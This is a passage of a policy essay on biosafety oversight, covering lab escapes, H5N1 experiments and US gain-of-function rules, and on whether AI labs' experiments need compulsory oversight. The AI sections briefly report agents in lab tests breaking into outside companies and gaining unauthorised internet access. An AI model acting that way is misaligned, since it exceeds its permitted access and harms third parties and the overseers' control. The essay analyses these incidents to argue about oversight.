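The virus that causes SARS, a severe respiratory disease, escaped from laboratories three times when researchers caught it in Singapore in August 2003, in Taiwan that December and in Beijing in spring 2004. Blacksell and colleagues count one case and 84 exposures in Singapore, one case and 74 exposures in Taiwan, and 11 cases and 747 exposures in Beijing, where the virus spread to other people. The mother of an infected student there died, but she is not among the review's eight deaths, which cover only laboratory staff and students. According to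 *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, the Singapore and Beijing laboratories operated at level 3 and the one in Taiwan at level 4, so even the highest level did not prevent an infection.

Investigators traced the Beijing outbreak to virus that staff thought they had killed and had moved to a room with weaker precautions. CDC made a similar mistake in June 2014. Staff at its bioterrorism laboratory tried to kill anthrax bacteria with a method they had not properly validated, then sent the samples to colleagues in lower-level laboratories, who handled them as harmless. Dozens of employees were at risk before someone noticed bacteria growing on a test plate. Nobody fell ill, but CDC closed the laboratory and halted shipments from its high-containment facilities. A year later, it emerged that an army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax after a similar failure.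 In all three cases the rooms and equipment worked as designed, but staff wrongly believed the material was safe. The AI tests that Irregular mistakenly left connected to the internet failed in much the same way.

The largest accident in the review happened at a factory, which a biosafety law limited to research would not have covered. In 2019, a plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant while making an animal vaccine, and the bacteria that escaped infected 10,528 people.

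### Self-review and gaps in coverage

The oldest complaint about biosafety committees is that each institution appoints the committee that judges its own work. A university gains grants and prestige from the experiments its committee reviews, and most members are usually colleagues of the applicants. In 2004, the Sunshine Project asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and reported that many had no useful records or rarely met. Defenders of local review reply that people on site know the rooms, equipment and staff better than a distant agency, and that most experiments carry too little risk to justify a national review. The San Diego minutes fit that defence. But local knowledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and three or more insiders can outvote two outside members.

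The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the system in 2009, reporting that no single agency was responsible for tracking the country's growing number of high-containment laboratories or for judging their combined risk. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives the number of level 3 laboratories in the United States in 2008 as 1,362 and describes the official worldwide number as unknown.

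In 2017 GAO found that the Select Agent Program was not fully independent, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories that the program regulates. The two departments accepted GAO's recommendations. They had already arranged for Agriculture to inspect CDC's laboratories, which at least prevents CDC from inspecting itself.

Some laboratories fall outside these oversight systems. The Association of Public Health Laboratories points out that the NIH Guidelines don't cover all of its members. A private company with no NIH money and no select agents may have no federal biosafety regulator and be subject only to general rules, such as those on worker safety. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that should have been empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed private laboratory with hundreds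 of mice and many vials labelled as pathogens.

Canada closed most of this gap by statute. Its law on human pathogens requires private and public laboratories to hold licences, with some exemptions, and to report exposures. Biosafety regulation can therefore include private firms, and the American arrangement is a political choice.

### NIH's revision of 2025 and 2026

NIH began reviewing its biosafety rules in September 2025 (NIH, 2025) and published a draft replacement for the Guidelines on 19 August 2026. It took comments until 19 October and planned to publish the final policy that autumn (NIH timeline, 2026).

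NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the old trigger for oversight with one that covers natural pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms, so an experiment like the one in San Diego would come under the policy. The policy would also apply to every institution that receives any NIH funding, even if the funding is for unrelated work, and institutions that break the rules could lose grants. Companies with no NIH funding would still be free to ignore it.

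The draft would reduce the burden on low-risk work. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the two sets of rules, one member or a small group could approve certain experiments on the committee's behalf, which the Guidelines don't allow. NIH would no longer receive reports of minor accidents. It would still have a say over the first request to lower containment for the more dangerous organisms, but committees could decide for themselves about organisms in risk group 2.

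In return, institutions would have to publish much more. They already have to post minutes online for committee meetings held since 1 June 2025. Under the draft, they would also post every incident report, including those that don't go to NIH, and keep it public for at least five years. In its *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026), NIH asks for lay language as far as possible. The draft would also bar members from reviewing projects they take part in or have a financial interest in, but it would keep the minimum of two outside members. NIH is relying mainly on publicity to keep committees honest. This could work for serious accidents, which journalists and neighbours will read about, but it may also discourage staff from reporting small errors that nobody else would have noticed.

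### Why the effect is hard to measure

No one can compare laboratories under these rules with similar laboratories that have none, because serious work with pathogens almost always follows some version of them. Comparing infections over time is only a little better. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories, cited by Blacksell and colleagues, found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Their worldwide total for two recent decades is much lower, and they think better practice may be part of the reason. But the 1951 researchers asked laboratories directly, while Blacksell and colleagues relied on public reports that they warn may be the "tip of the iceberg". Diagnosis and treatment have also improved since 1951.

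Comparisons between organisms have a similar problem. Only 1% of the infections in the review came from the most dangerous risk group, and 81% came from risk group 2. Strict containment may explain part of the difference, but far fewer people work with the most dangerous organisms.

More reports can also mean better reporting. HHS and USDA, the federal health and agriculture departments, received 83 reports of thefts, losses and releases between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape* gives 639 reports of releases to CDC for 2004 to 2010. If the two counts are comparable, reports averaged at least 139 a year from 2007 to 2010. At least part of the increase probably came from better reporting, because the Texas A&M case became public in 2007 and gave every other institution a reason to report. More recently, releases fell from 193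 in 2018 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2022) to 158 in 2020 (Federal Select Agent Program, *Report to Congress*, 2021), then rose to 273 in 2024.

Minor incidents are the easiest to hide or miss. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concludes that every existing list of these exposures is incomplete, partly because the underlying accounts rely on self-reporting. NIH's draft proposes a national centre to collect and analyse anonymised reports of incidents and near misses. To calculate accident rates, the centre would also need data on how much work laboratories do.

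Incident reports can still reveal causes and suggest remedies without an overall accident rate. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience, which suggests that training beginners would not have been enough. Blacksell and colleagues describe a much older study of 50 typhoid infections in laboratories. The investigators knew the route of infection in 23 cases, and in 16 of those the person had sucked liquid into a glass tube by mouth, which laboratories now forbid.

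## How reviews of dual-use biological research work

A biosafety committee mostly decides how to contain an experiment. Under a second American system, reviewers consider whether scientists should do the experiment at all, on what conditions, and how much of the result they should publish. This system covers dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate biological research whose results or products someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Containment alone can't prevent such misuse, because a reader elsewhere could repeat a published experiment.

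Much of the argument is about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Most of this research, such as altering bacteria to produce insulin, is uncontroversial. The disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn how it might evolve or to prepare vaccines against it.

In 2004, after the anthrax attacks, a committee of the US National Academies chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could give advice but could not stop an experiment or a publication.

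### The H5N1 experiments

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. Two NIH-funded groups investigated, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both used ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Fouchier's group altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka's worked with a hybrid flu virus that carried an H5N1 protein. By the second half of 2011, each group had a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets.

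Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the advisory board to examine both. On 20 December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists and health agencies that needed them.

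On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a further delay. The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

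The board gave several reasons for changing its mind. It now thought that the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets infected with his virus through the air had not died of it. And officials had found no workable way to share the full papers with only some readers. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. The researchers' pause, planned for 60 days, lasted about a year, until January 2013.

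The review came too late to address whether the experiments should be done. When the board first saw the papers, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his findings at a conference, so the board could only advise on how much more the public should learn. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, complains in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began. This is a strong argument for reviewing such work before anyone funds it, whatever one thinks of the experiments. American policy gradually moved toward this kind of early review.

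### Why the risk estimates are so far apart

Kawaoka defended the research in early 2012 by arguing that H5N1 was already circulating in birds and might acquire the same abilities on its own. He said that if health agencies knew which mutations mattered, they could look for them in samples from infected birds and people, and prepare vaccines. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded both groups, made a similar case that year. Wain-Hobson quotes him as saying that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature, and that staying ahead of it justified experiments that might look risky.

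Wain-Hobson replies that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that the next one came from a coronavirus, not H5N1. This is a fair objection to claims that the work can forecast pandemics. It is weaker against the claim about surveillance, since laboratories do check new H5N1 samples for some of these mutations. But nobody has shown how much earlier a government would act because of such a check, so the size of the benefit is also a guess.

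Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, published the best-known estimate of the risk in the journal *mBio* in December 2014. They counted four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at American level 3 laboratories that handled select agents, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Earlier modelling suggested that one infection with a readily transmissible flu virus would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting a widespread outbreak. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

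Even such small odds matter because a flu pandemic can infect a quarter or more of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered viruses that would kill 1% to 60% of the people infected, and estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over many years with no pandemic and a very few catastrophic ones. At the same odds, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic.

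Fouchier replied in *mBio* the following month that averages across other laboratories were of little use for estimating the risk at his own. His staff worked in a specially built facility with sealed cabinets and breathing protection. They were vaccinated, and had antiviral drugs and isolation arrangements in case of an exposure. Allowing for these precautions, he concluded that his work would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than three million times less likely than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate.

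The two sides used different evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the accident record, which includes mistakes nobody planned for. But four infections are too few to estimate a rate with confidence, and none of them involved flu. Fouchier started from his laboratory's design and lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution. That method works only if the precautions rarely fail together. A badly trained worker might misuse a safety cabinet and also fail to report an exposure. Staff might also take a dangerous virus out of the protected area without knowing it. In 2014, the CDC discovered that it had sent another government laboratory a sample of mild poultry flu contaminated with H5N1.

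They also disagreed about the virus. Transmission between ferrets doesn't prove that a virus would spread between people. The 60% death rate probably overstates the danger, because doctors are more likely to test people who are seriously ill and because a strain that spreads more easily might be less deadly. Settling these points would require an unethical experiment.

Fouchier's estimate of one accident in 33 billion years is the harder one to believe, because no laboratory has a long enough record to support it. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure could still be ten times too high for a very well-run laboratory. NIH commissioned a fuller study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, but it mostly compared the risks of different experiments because the data on accidents were too poor to give absolute probabilities.

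### The rules from 2012 to 2024

The United States changed its rules several times while this dispute went on.

| Date | Measure | What it covered | Who reviewed the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First dual-use policy | 15 pathogens and toxins, and seven experimental effects | Federal funding agencies |
| September 2014 | Policy for institutions | The same pathogens, toxins and effects | The institution, then the funding agency |
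| October 2014 to December 2017 | Funding pause | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | NIH, which could grant exemptions |
| December 2017 | Framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Pathogens made more transmissible or harmful that could cause a pandemic | A panel of the health department, HHS |
| May 2024 | Unified policy | A much longer list of pathogens, and a separate category for possible pandemics | The institution and funding agency, with a departmental review for the most dangerous work |

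The first policy appeared on 29 March 2012, as the advisory board was reconsidering the ferret papers. It required agencies to review the research they already funded. The 2014 policy required researchers and their institutions to take the first step by identifying risky projects and drawing up plans to reduce the danger.

The funding pause followed a summer in which CDC mishandled anthrax and flu samples and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended when HHS adopted its 2017 framework, which required a panel to examine certain proposals before NIH could fund them. The panel had to consider whether a safer experiment could answer the same question and whether the likely benefits justified the risks. The framework did not cover surveillance or vaccine production.

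### How the 2024 policy worked

The May 2024 policy combined the older rules and divided research into two categories: dual-use research of concern (Category 1) and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (Category 2). According to NIH, the Category 1 list of agents grew to include all select agents, everything in the most dangerous risk group, and most of the group below it.

In an invented example of how the steps fitted together, a university team wants NIH money to study how easily the plague bacterium could become resistant to a new antibiotic. The lead researcher first finds the bacterium on the list of agents. The researcher then checks the proposal against a list of nine experimental outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade detection or making it resistant to treatment. The proposal matches the outcome on resistance to treatment. If the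 team had planned only to test whether the drug cured infected animals, with no reason to expect resistance, the special review would probably have ended at this step.

The researcher then sends the proposal to the university's review committee, which asks whether the results could readily help someone cause serious harm. In this example, the committee decides that they could, because an attacker might want a strain that doctors can't treat. The committee and the researcher write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The team agrees to start with a harmless relative of the bacterium, restrict access to any resistant samples, and decide with NIH beforehand what to publish.

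NIH reviews the assessment and the plan. It can ask for changes, refuse funding, or fund the project on condition that the team follows the plan. The team would also need separate approval from the Select Agent Program for resistance experiments. A proposal to make a flu virus spread more easily between people would have fallen into Category 2 and needed a further department-level review before NIH could fund it.

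The obvious weakness of this design is that its first step depends on a researcher who wants the grant and knows that an honest "yes" will bring months of extra work. The university and NIH could catch a wrong answer, but they would usually rely on the researcher's own description of the experiment.

### The 2025 order and the rules now in force

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. On 18 June, NIH issued instructions for terminating or suspending such projects, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

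The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came more than ten months late and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It uses seven outcomes rather than a fixed list of pathogens. These include greater harm, greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

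Research that only might produce one of the outcomes can still receive funding, but a new federal review body must examine it first. The researcher has to change the experiment so that it won't produce any of them. If it unexpectedly does, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research abroad that involves countries or organisations the government considers a concern.

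The plague proposal aims to produce resistance, so under these rules NIH could not fund it with any safety plan if resistant plague could do serious damage to society. Under the 2024 policy, the same team could have gone ahead with conditions. A study that might produce resistance as a side effect could go to the new review body, provided the team redesigned it to avoid that result.

The new system is not yet fully working. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to create the review body. It set two deadlines for their detailed guidance, 17 November 2026 (120 days) and 16 January 2027 (180 days). According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous must remain on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of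 regulatory changes, still showed the projects on hold and advised institutions to watch for guidance. Going into December 2026, the July policy is the current federal policy, but the suspension that began in 2025 still governs the flagged projects.

### What the reviews have achieved

The panel that HHS set up in 2017 had reviewed only three projects by 2022, and it approved two of them, both on flu. Supporters could say this shows that very little research is truly dangerous. Critics suspected that NIH was referring too few projects to the panel. The number alone can't settle this, because outsiders couldn't see which projects NIH had considered and decided not to refer.

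The panel also worked in secret. In February 2019 a reporter for *Science* revealed that HHS had approved flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier the previous year without announcing it. HHS said the reviews contained confidential information about grant proposals. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected in the *Washington Post* that the public couldn't see who had reviewed the work or why they thought the benefits justified it. Their complaint was reasonable, since HHS could have published its reasons without the laboratory details.

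The 2026 policy is an improvement here. The review body must provide its members' names, confirm they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. Each year it can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers stated their work raised no concern, which would help show whether dangerous projects are being missed. But the agencies that fund the research set up this "independent" body, and it can only make recommendations to them. The university committees below it need no outside members, although the policy encourages institutions to include local people.

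Disagreements over definitions have caused just as much trouble. In 2021, Fauci and Senator Rand Paul argued in public hearings about whether NIH had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. NIH had funded experiments there on hybrid bat coronaviruses through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, and in one of them the infected mice became sicker than expected. Those viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. Paul used the ordinary meaning of "gain-of-function", while Fauci used the narrower definition in the 2017 framework, which covered only work that scientists could reasonably anticipate would create a potential pandemic pathogen. GAO later criticised the framework because it gave no standard for what researchers should "reasonably anticipate".

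The new rules are less clear than the "single, clear standard" described in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from the HHS preparedness office. The policy explains that an outcome counts as a potential result if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". But a "substantial risk" leads to a ban, while a mere possibility leads to a review, and the policy gives no figure for either. Two careful committees could easily disagree about whether the same experiment should be banned or reviewed.

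There is still a good reason to drop the list, which is easy to apply but misses any organism that nobody thought to include. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the change because no set of lists can anticipate everything biologists might try. But far more researchers must now make a difficult judgment about their own work, and if they get it wrong, they and their institution can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

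Both of the government's suspensions have delayed useful work. The 2014 pause initially stopped researchers from adapting the MERS virus to infect mice, which they needed to do to test treatments, though NIH exempted some of these projects within months. In July 2025, *Science* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies under the new order. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the 2026 policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

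Under the policy, the review body should normally finish within 90 days, or within 30 when a project is urgent for national security or a declared health emergency. Those limits are reasonable for a grant that will run for several years, but they don't help a researcher whose project is waiting for the reviewers to be appointed.

### Research without federal money

In 2018, a team at the University of Alberta published a paper on how it had reconstructed horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The drug company Tonix Pharmaceuticals had paid for the work, hoping to develop a vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to re-create smallpox. The American reviews did not apply, because the work took place in Canada with private money, and horsepox was not on the American list anyway.

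The 2026 policy would cover an experiment like this if the US government funded it, since re-creating an extinct pathogen is one of the seven outcomes. Private funding remains a gap. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must check all their research against the definitions and report privately funded work of this kind once a year, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. A university could therefore use a donor's money for an experiment that NIH is forbidden to support. A company with no federal funding doesn't have to report such work, although the government warns that ignoring the policy could count against the company if it later seeks federal money or contracts.

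Purely computational research is also largely exempt. Scientists may use software to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign organisation of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make a dangerous agent in the laboratory.

The government acknowledges the policy's main gap in the first footnote. Stopping this research at every American organisation would take a new statute, as Jones Day (2026) also points out, and officials are still exploring what to do about private funding.

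## Whether oversight should be compulsory

Conditions on research grants would not bind the large AI developers, so outside oversight of their experiments needs either a new law or their consent.

AI executives and politicians disagree about whether oversight should be compulsory. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for "more serious and binding regulation" modelled on aviation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, welcomes a federal framework but thinks companies should start without one, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development because "whoever wins AI, wins", as Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology companies signed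 in September, is voluntary. By contrast, Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as British prime minister, said in an interview published by The Indian Express that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

### The case for compulsion

When an experiment goes wrong, people outside the lab bear much of the harm, but they have no say in how carefully the lab runs it. This matters only if the lab escapes most of the consequences, as labs mostly did in 2026. Hugging Face's staff had to clean up after OpenAI's test, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it only when Anthropic told them. A lab can face lawsuits, investigations and wary customers after an incident, but these consequences bear little relation to the damage, and the lab avoids them if nobody traces the intrusion to it.

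Competition makes the problem worse because precautions take money and time, and a rival that skips them can release its model sooner. An article in Lawfare warns of a contagion effect, in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken other companies' incentives to act responsibly. OpenAI made a similar complaint in an essay on 30 November. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and it wants shared standards so that cautious labs aren't at a disadvantage.

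This argument assumes that customers, investors and employees don't reward caution enough to make up for the lost time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives some evidence that employees do reward it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies take much more interest in the practice. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and recruits can only respond to practices they have heard of. Few people outside a lab know how well it contains its internal tests.

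Labs could try to escape the race by agreeing to be careful together, but competition law limits what rivals may agree. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman replies that companies can begin coordinating without an exemption from antitrust law. Both could be right, since a competition authority is unlikely to object to an agreement on how to monitor a sandbox but might object to one that delays new products.

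Outsiders also know very little about what labs run. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that the public can't fully rely on labs to report how safe their models are. Chan suspects that the evaluations labs publish may not represent how they actually used the models. AISI can't fill this gap, because it has no regulatory power and receives no information about how companies train the leading models. Labs may also take months to disclose an incident. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google said in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test the previous May, and said so only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) bases its recommendations on "trust but verify", but a lab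 that is free to refuse access can prevent anyone from verifying its claims.

Finally, a lab can withdraw a voluntary promise or deliver less than it offered. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a lab with close to an employee's access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He still considers what they have done useful. But an evaluator who gets less access than promised has no legal right to the rest.

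### A precaution worth buying that the lab won't buy

A lab can reasonably decline a precaution that society would want. Suppose a lab's cyber tests could do $200 million of harm to other people. Better monitoring would cost $2 million a year and cut the annual chance of that harm from 4% to 1%. Expected harm (the chance multiplied by the loss) would fall from $8 million a year to $2 million, so society would save $6 million a year for $2 million in monitoring.

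The lab, however, would bear only a fifth of the harm, through compensation and lost business. Monitoring would reduce its own expected loss from $1.6 million to $400,000, saving it $1.2 million, so the lab would not spend $2 million on it. Even a careful, well-informed lab could make this decision. It would buy the monitoring only if it expected to bear more than a third of the harm.

A law requiring the lab to buy the monitoring would leave society $4 million a year better off. But if the monitoring cut the chance only from 4% to 3.5%, it would save $1 million and cost $2 million, so the law would leave society worse off. A regulator therefore needs a rough idea of how well a precaution works, and the lab usually knows this better.

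Amodei explains in his June essay that regulators often lack the information they need, and that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is hard to manage them. This is a good reason for caution about early regulation, and Anthropic once accepted it. If Congress had written rules in 2023 or 2024, they might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. So Anthropic supported laws that required disclosure and little else. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. For agent experiments, the incidents of 2026 support his view, because they showed which precautions had been missing.

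### Whether liability would be enough

Courts could make labs pay for harm after it happens. If the lab in the example expected to pay the full $200 million, the monitoring would save it $6 million, so the lab would buy the monitoring without being required to. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the lab, which knows most about its own tests. But liability works only if victims can find out and prove who harmed them, and if the lab can pay. Even then, competition may prevent it from working. The table shows what the same monitoring is worth to a lab in different circumstances.

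| Circumstances | Expected saving to the lab | Cost to the lab | Does it buy the monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bears a fifth of the harm | $1.2 million | $2 million | No |
| It pays for all the harm | $6 million | $2 million | Yes |
| It pays for all the harm, but victims can prove their case only a quarter of the time | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
| It goes bankrupt if it has to pay more than $20 million | $0.6 million | $2 million | No |
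| It pays for all the harm, but the delay costs it $5 million in sales to rivals | $6 million | $7 million | No |

The bankrupt company in the fourth row could be a small contractor that tests models for several large labs. In the last row, the lab counts the $5 million as a loss, but society as a whole doesn't lose it because rivals gain the sales that the lab loses. A rule that bound every lab would remove most of that cost because no rival could get ahead by skipping the precaution. Liability would remove it only if the rivals also expected to pay for their accidents.

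Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, also has gaps. American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior resembles seriously wrongful human conduct. He also proposes a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. This would help victims who can show what an agent did but not which of the developer's decisions caused it. Courts would probably take years to make these changes.

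Damages cannot fully deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, from 2024, proposes charging developers for the risk of such a catastrophe when their systems cause smaller, related harms. Under this approach, a court might have made OpenAI pay much more than Hugging Face lost, because the incident showed a risk of something much worse. The idea is attractive in principle, but a judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

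*Where We Are Headed Part II*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is sceptical of broad liability. It compares an AI developer to someone who sells spring water that gives people human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers do afterwards. The comparison is reasonable when customers misuse a released model, but it is weak for an experiment, because the lab or its contractor chose the task, connected the tools and started the run.

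Few of those quoted here would rely on liability alone. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, Amodei asks for regulation in addition to existing liability, and says that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Regulation would also make liability more effective. Victims can't sue over an intrusion nobody has disclosed, so compulsory monitoring and reporting would bring more of the harm to court. Liability is weakest against a public body such as AISI, which would pay any damages with taxpayers' money.

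### How far the labs restrained themselves in 2026

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI labs will sometimes slow down voluntarily. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained unauthorised internet access, and it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

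Anthropic went further in one respect by acting without a new incident. On 30 November, it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next models from November until at least January, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It will now wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

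These decisions cost money, but most are weak evidence of how labs run dangerous experiments. No agent acts through tools during ordinary pretraining, so a lab could delay pretraining for a year and still run careless cyber tests. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public, but OpenAI had already run the internal tests that raised concerns. OpenAI's pauses in reinforcement learning and evaluation are more relevant, but they came after agents had caused trouble, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume. It had already restarted cyber evaluations too soon in July.

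It is also unclear how much restraint hurts a company. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay, but they evidently did not panic. The same article reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a company can delay one model by six weeks and still improve its models much faster than it did in 2025.

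Restraint at two labs does not bind the others. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI, which paused in August, with Meta, which was speeding up. Constantin reports that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

The best evidence against relying on voluntary pledges is that Anthropic withdrew one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the earlier version, the company would stop training a model that crossed a capability threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that pledge. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers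 with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports, and to matching a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes its reviewers' initial reaction as negative, mainly because the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the new reports, which they valued for their transparency, but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They also worried that other labs would use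 the change as an excuse.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model anyway, so the pledge was evidently not necessary for restraint. But outsiders can't predict when a lab will choose restraint. Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge is also one of the better arguments for a law, since a legal duty would apply to the competitors that were moving ahead quickly. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

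Voluntary standards have the advantage that companies can change them faster than legislatures can change laws. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). In his September essay, Amodei therefore wanted companies to set standards together while lawmakers prepared a statute, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI already writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, before starting reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Lawmakers could study how well such documents work before requiring them from all labs.

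### Objections and replies

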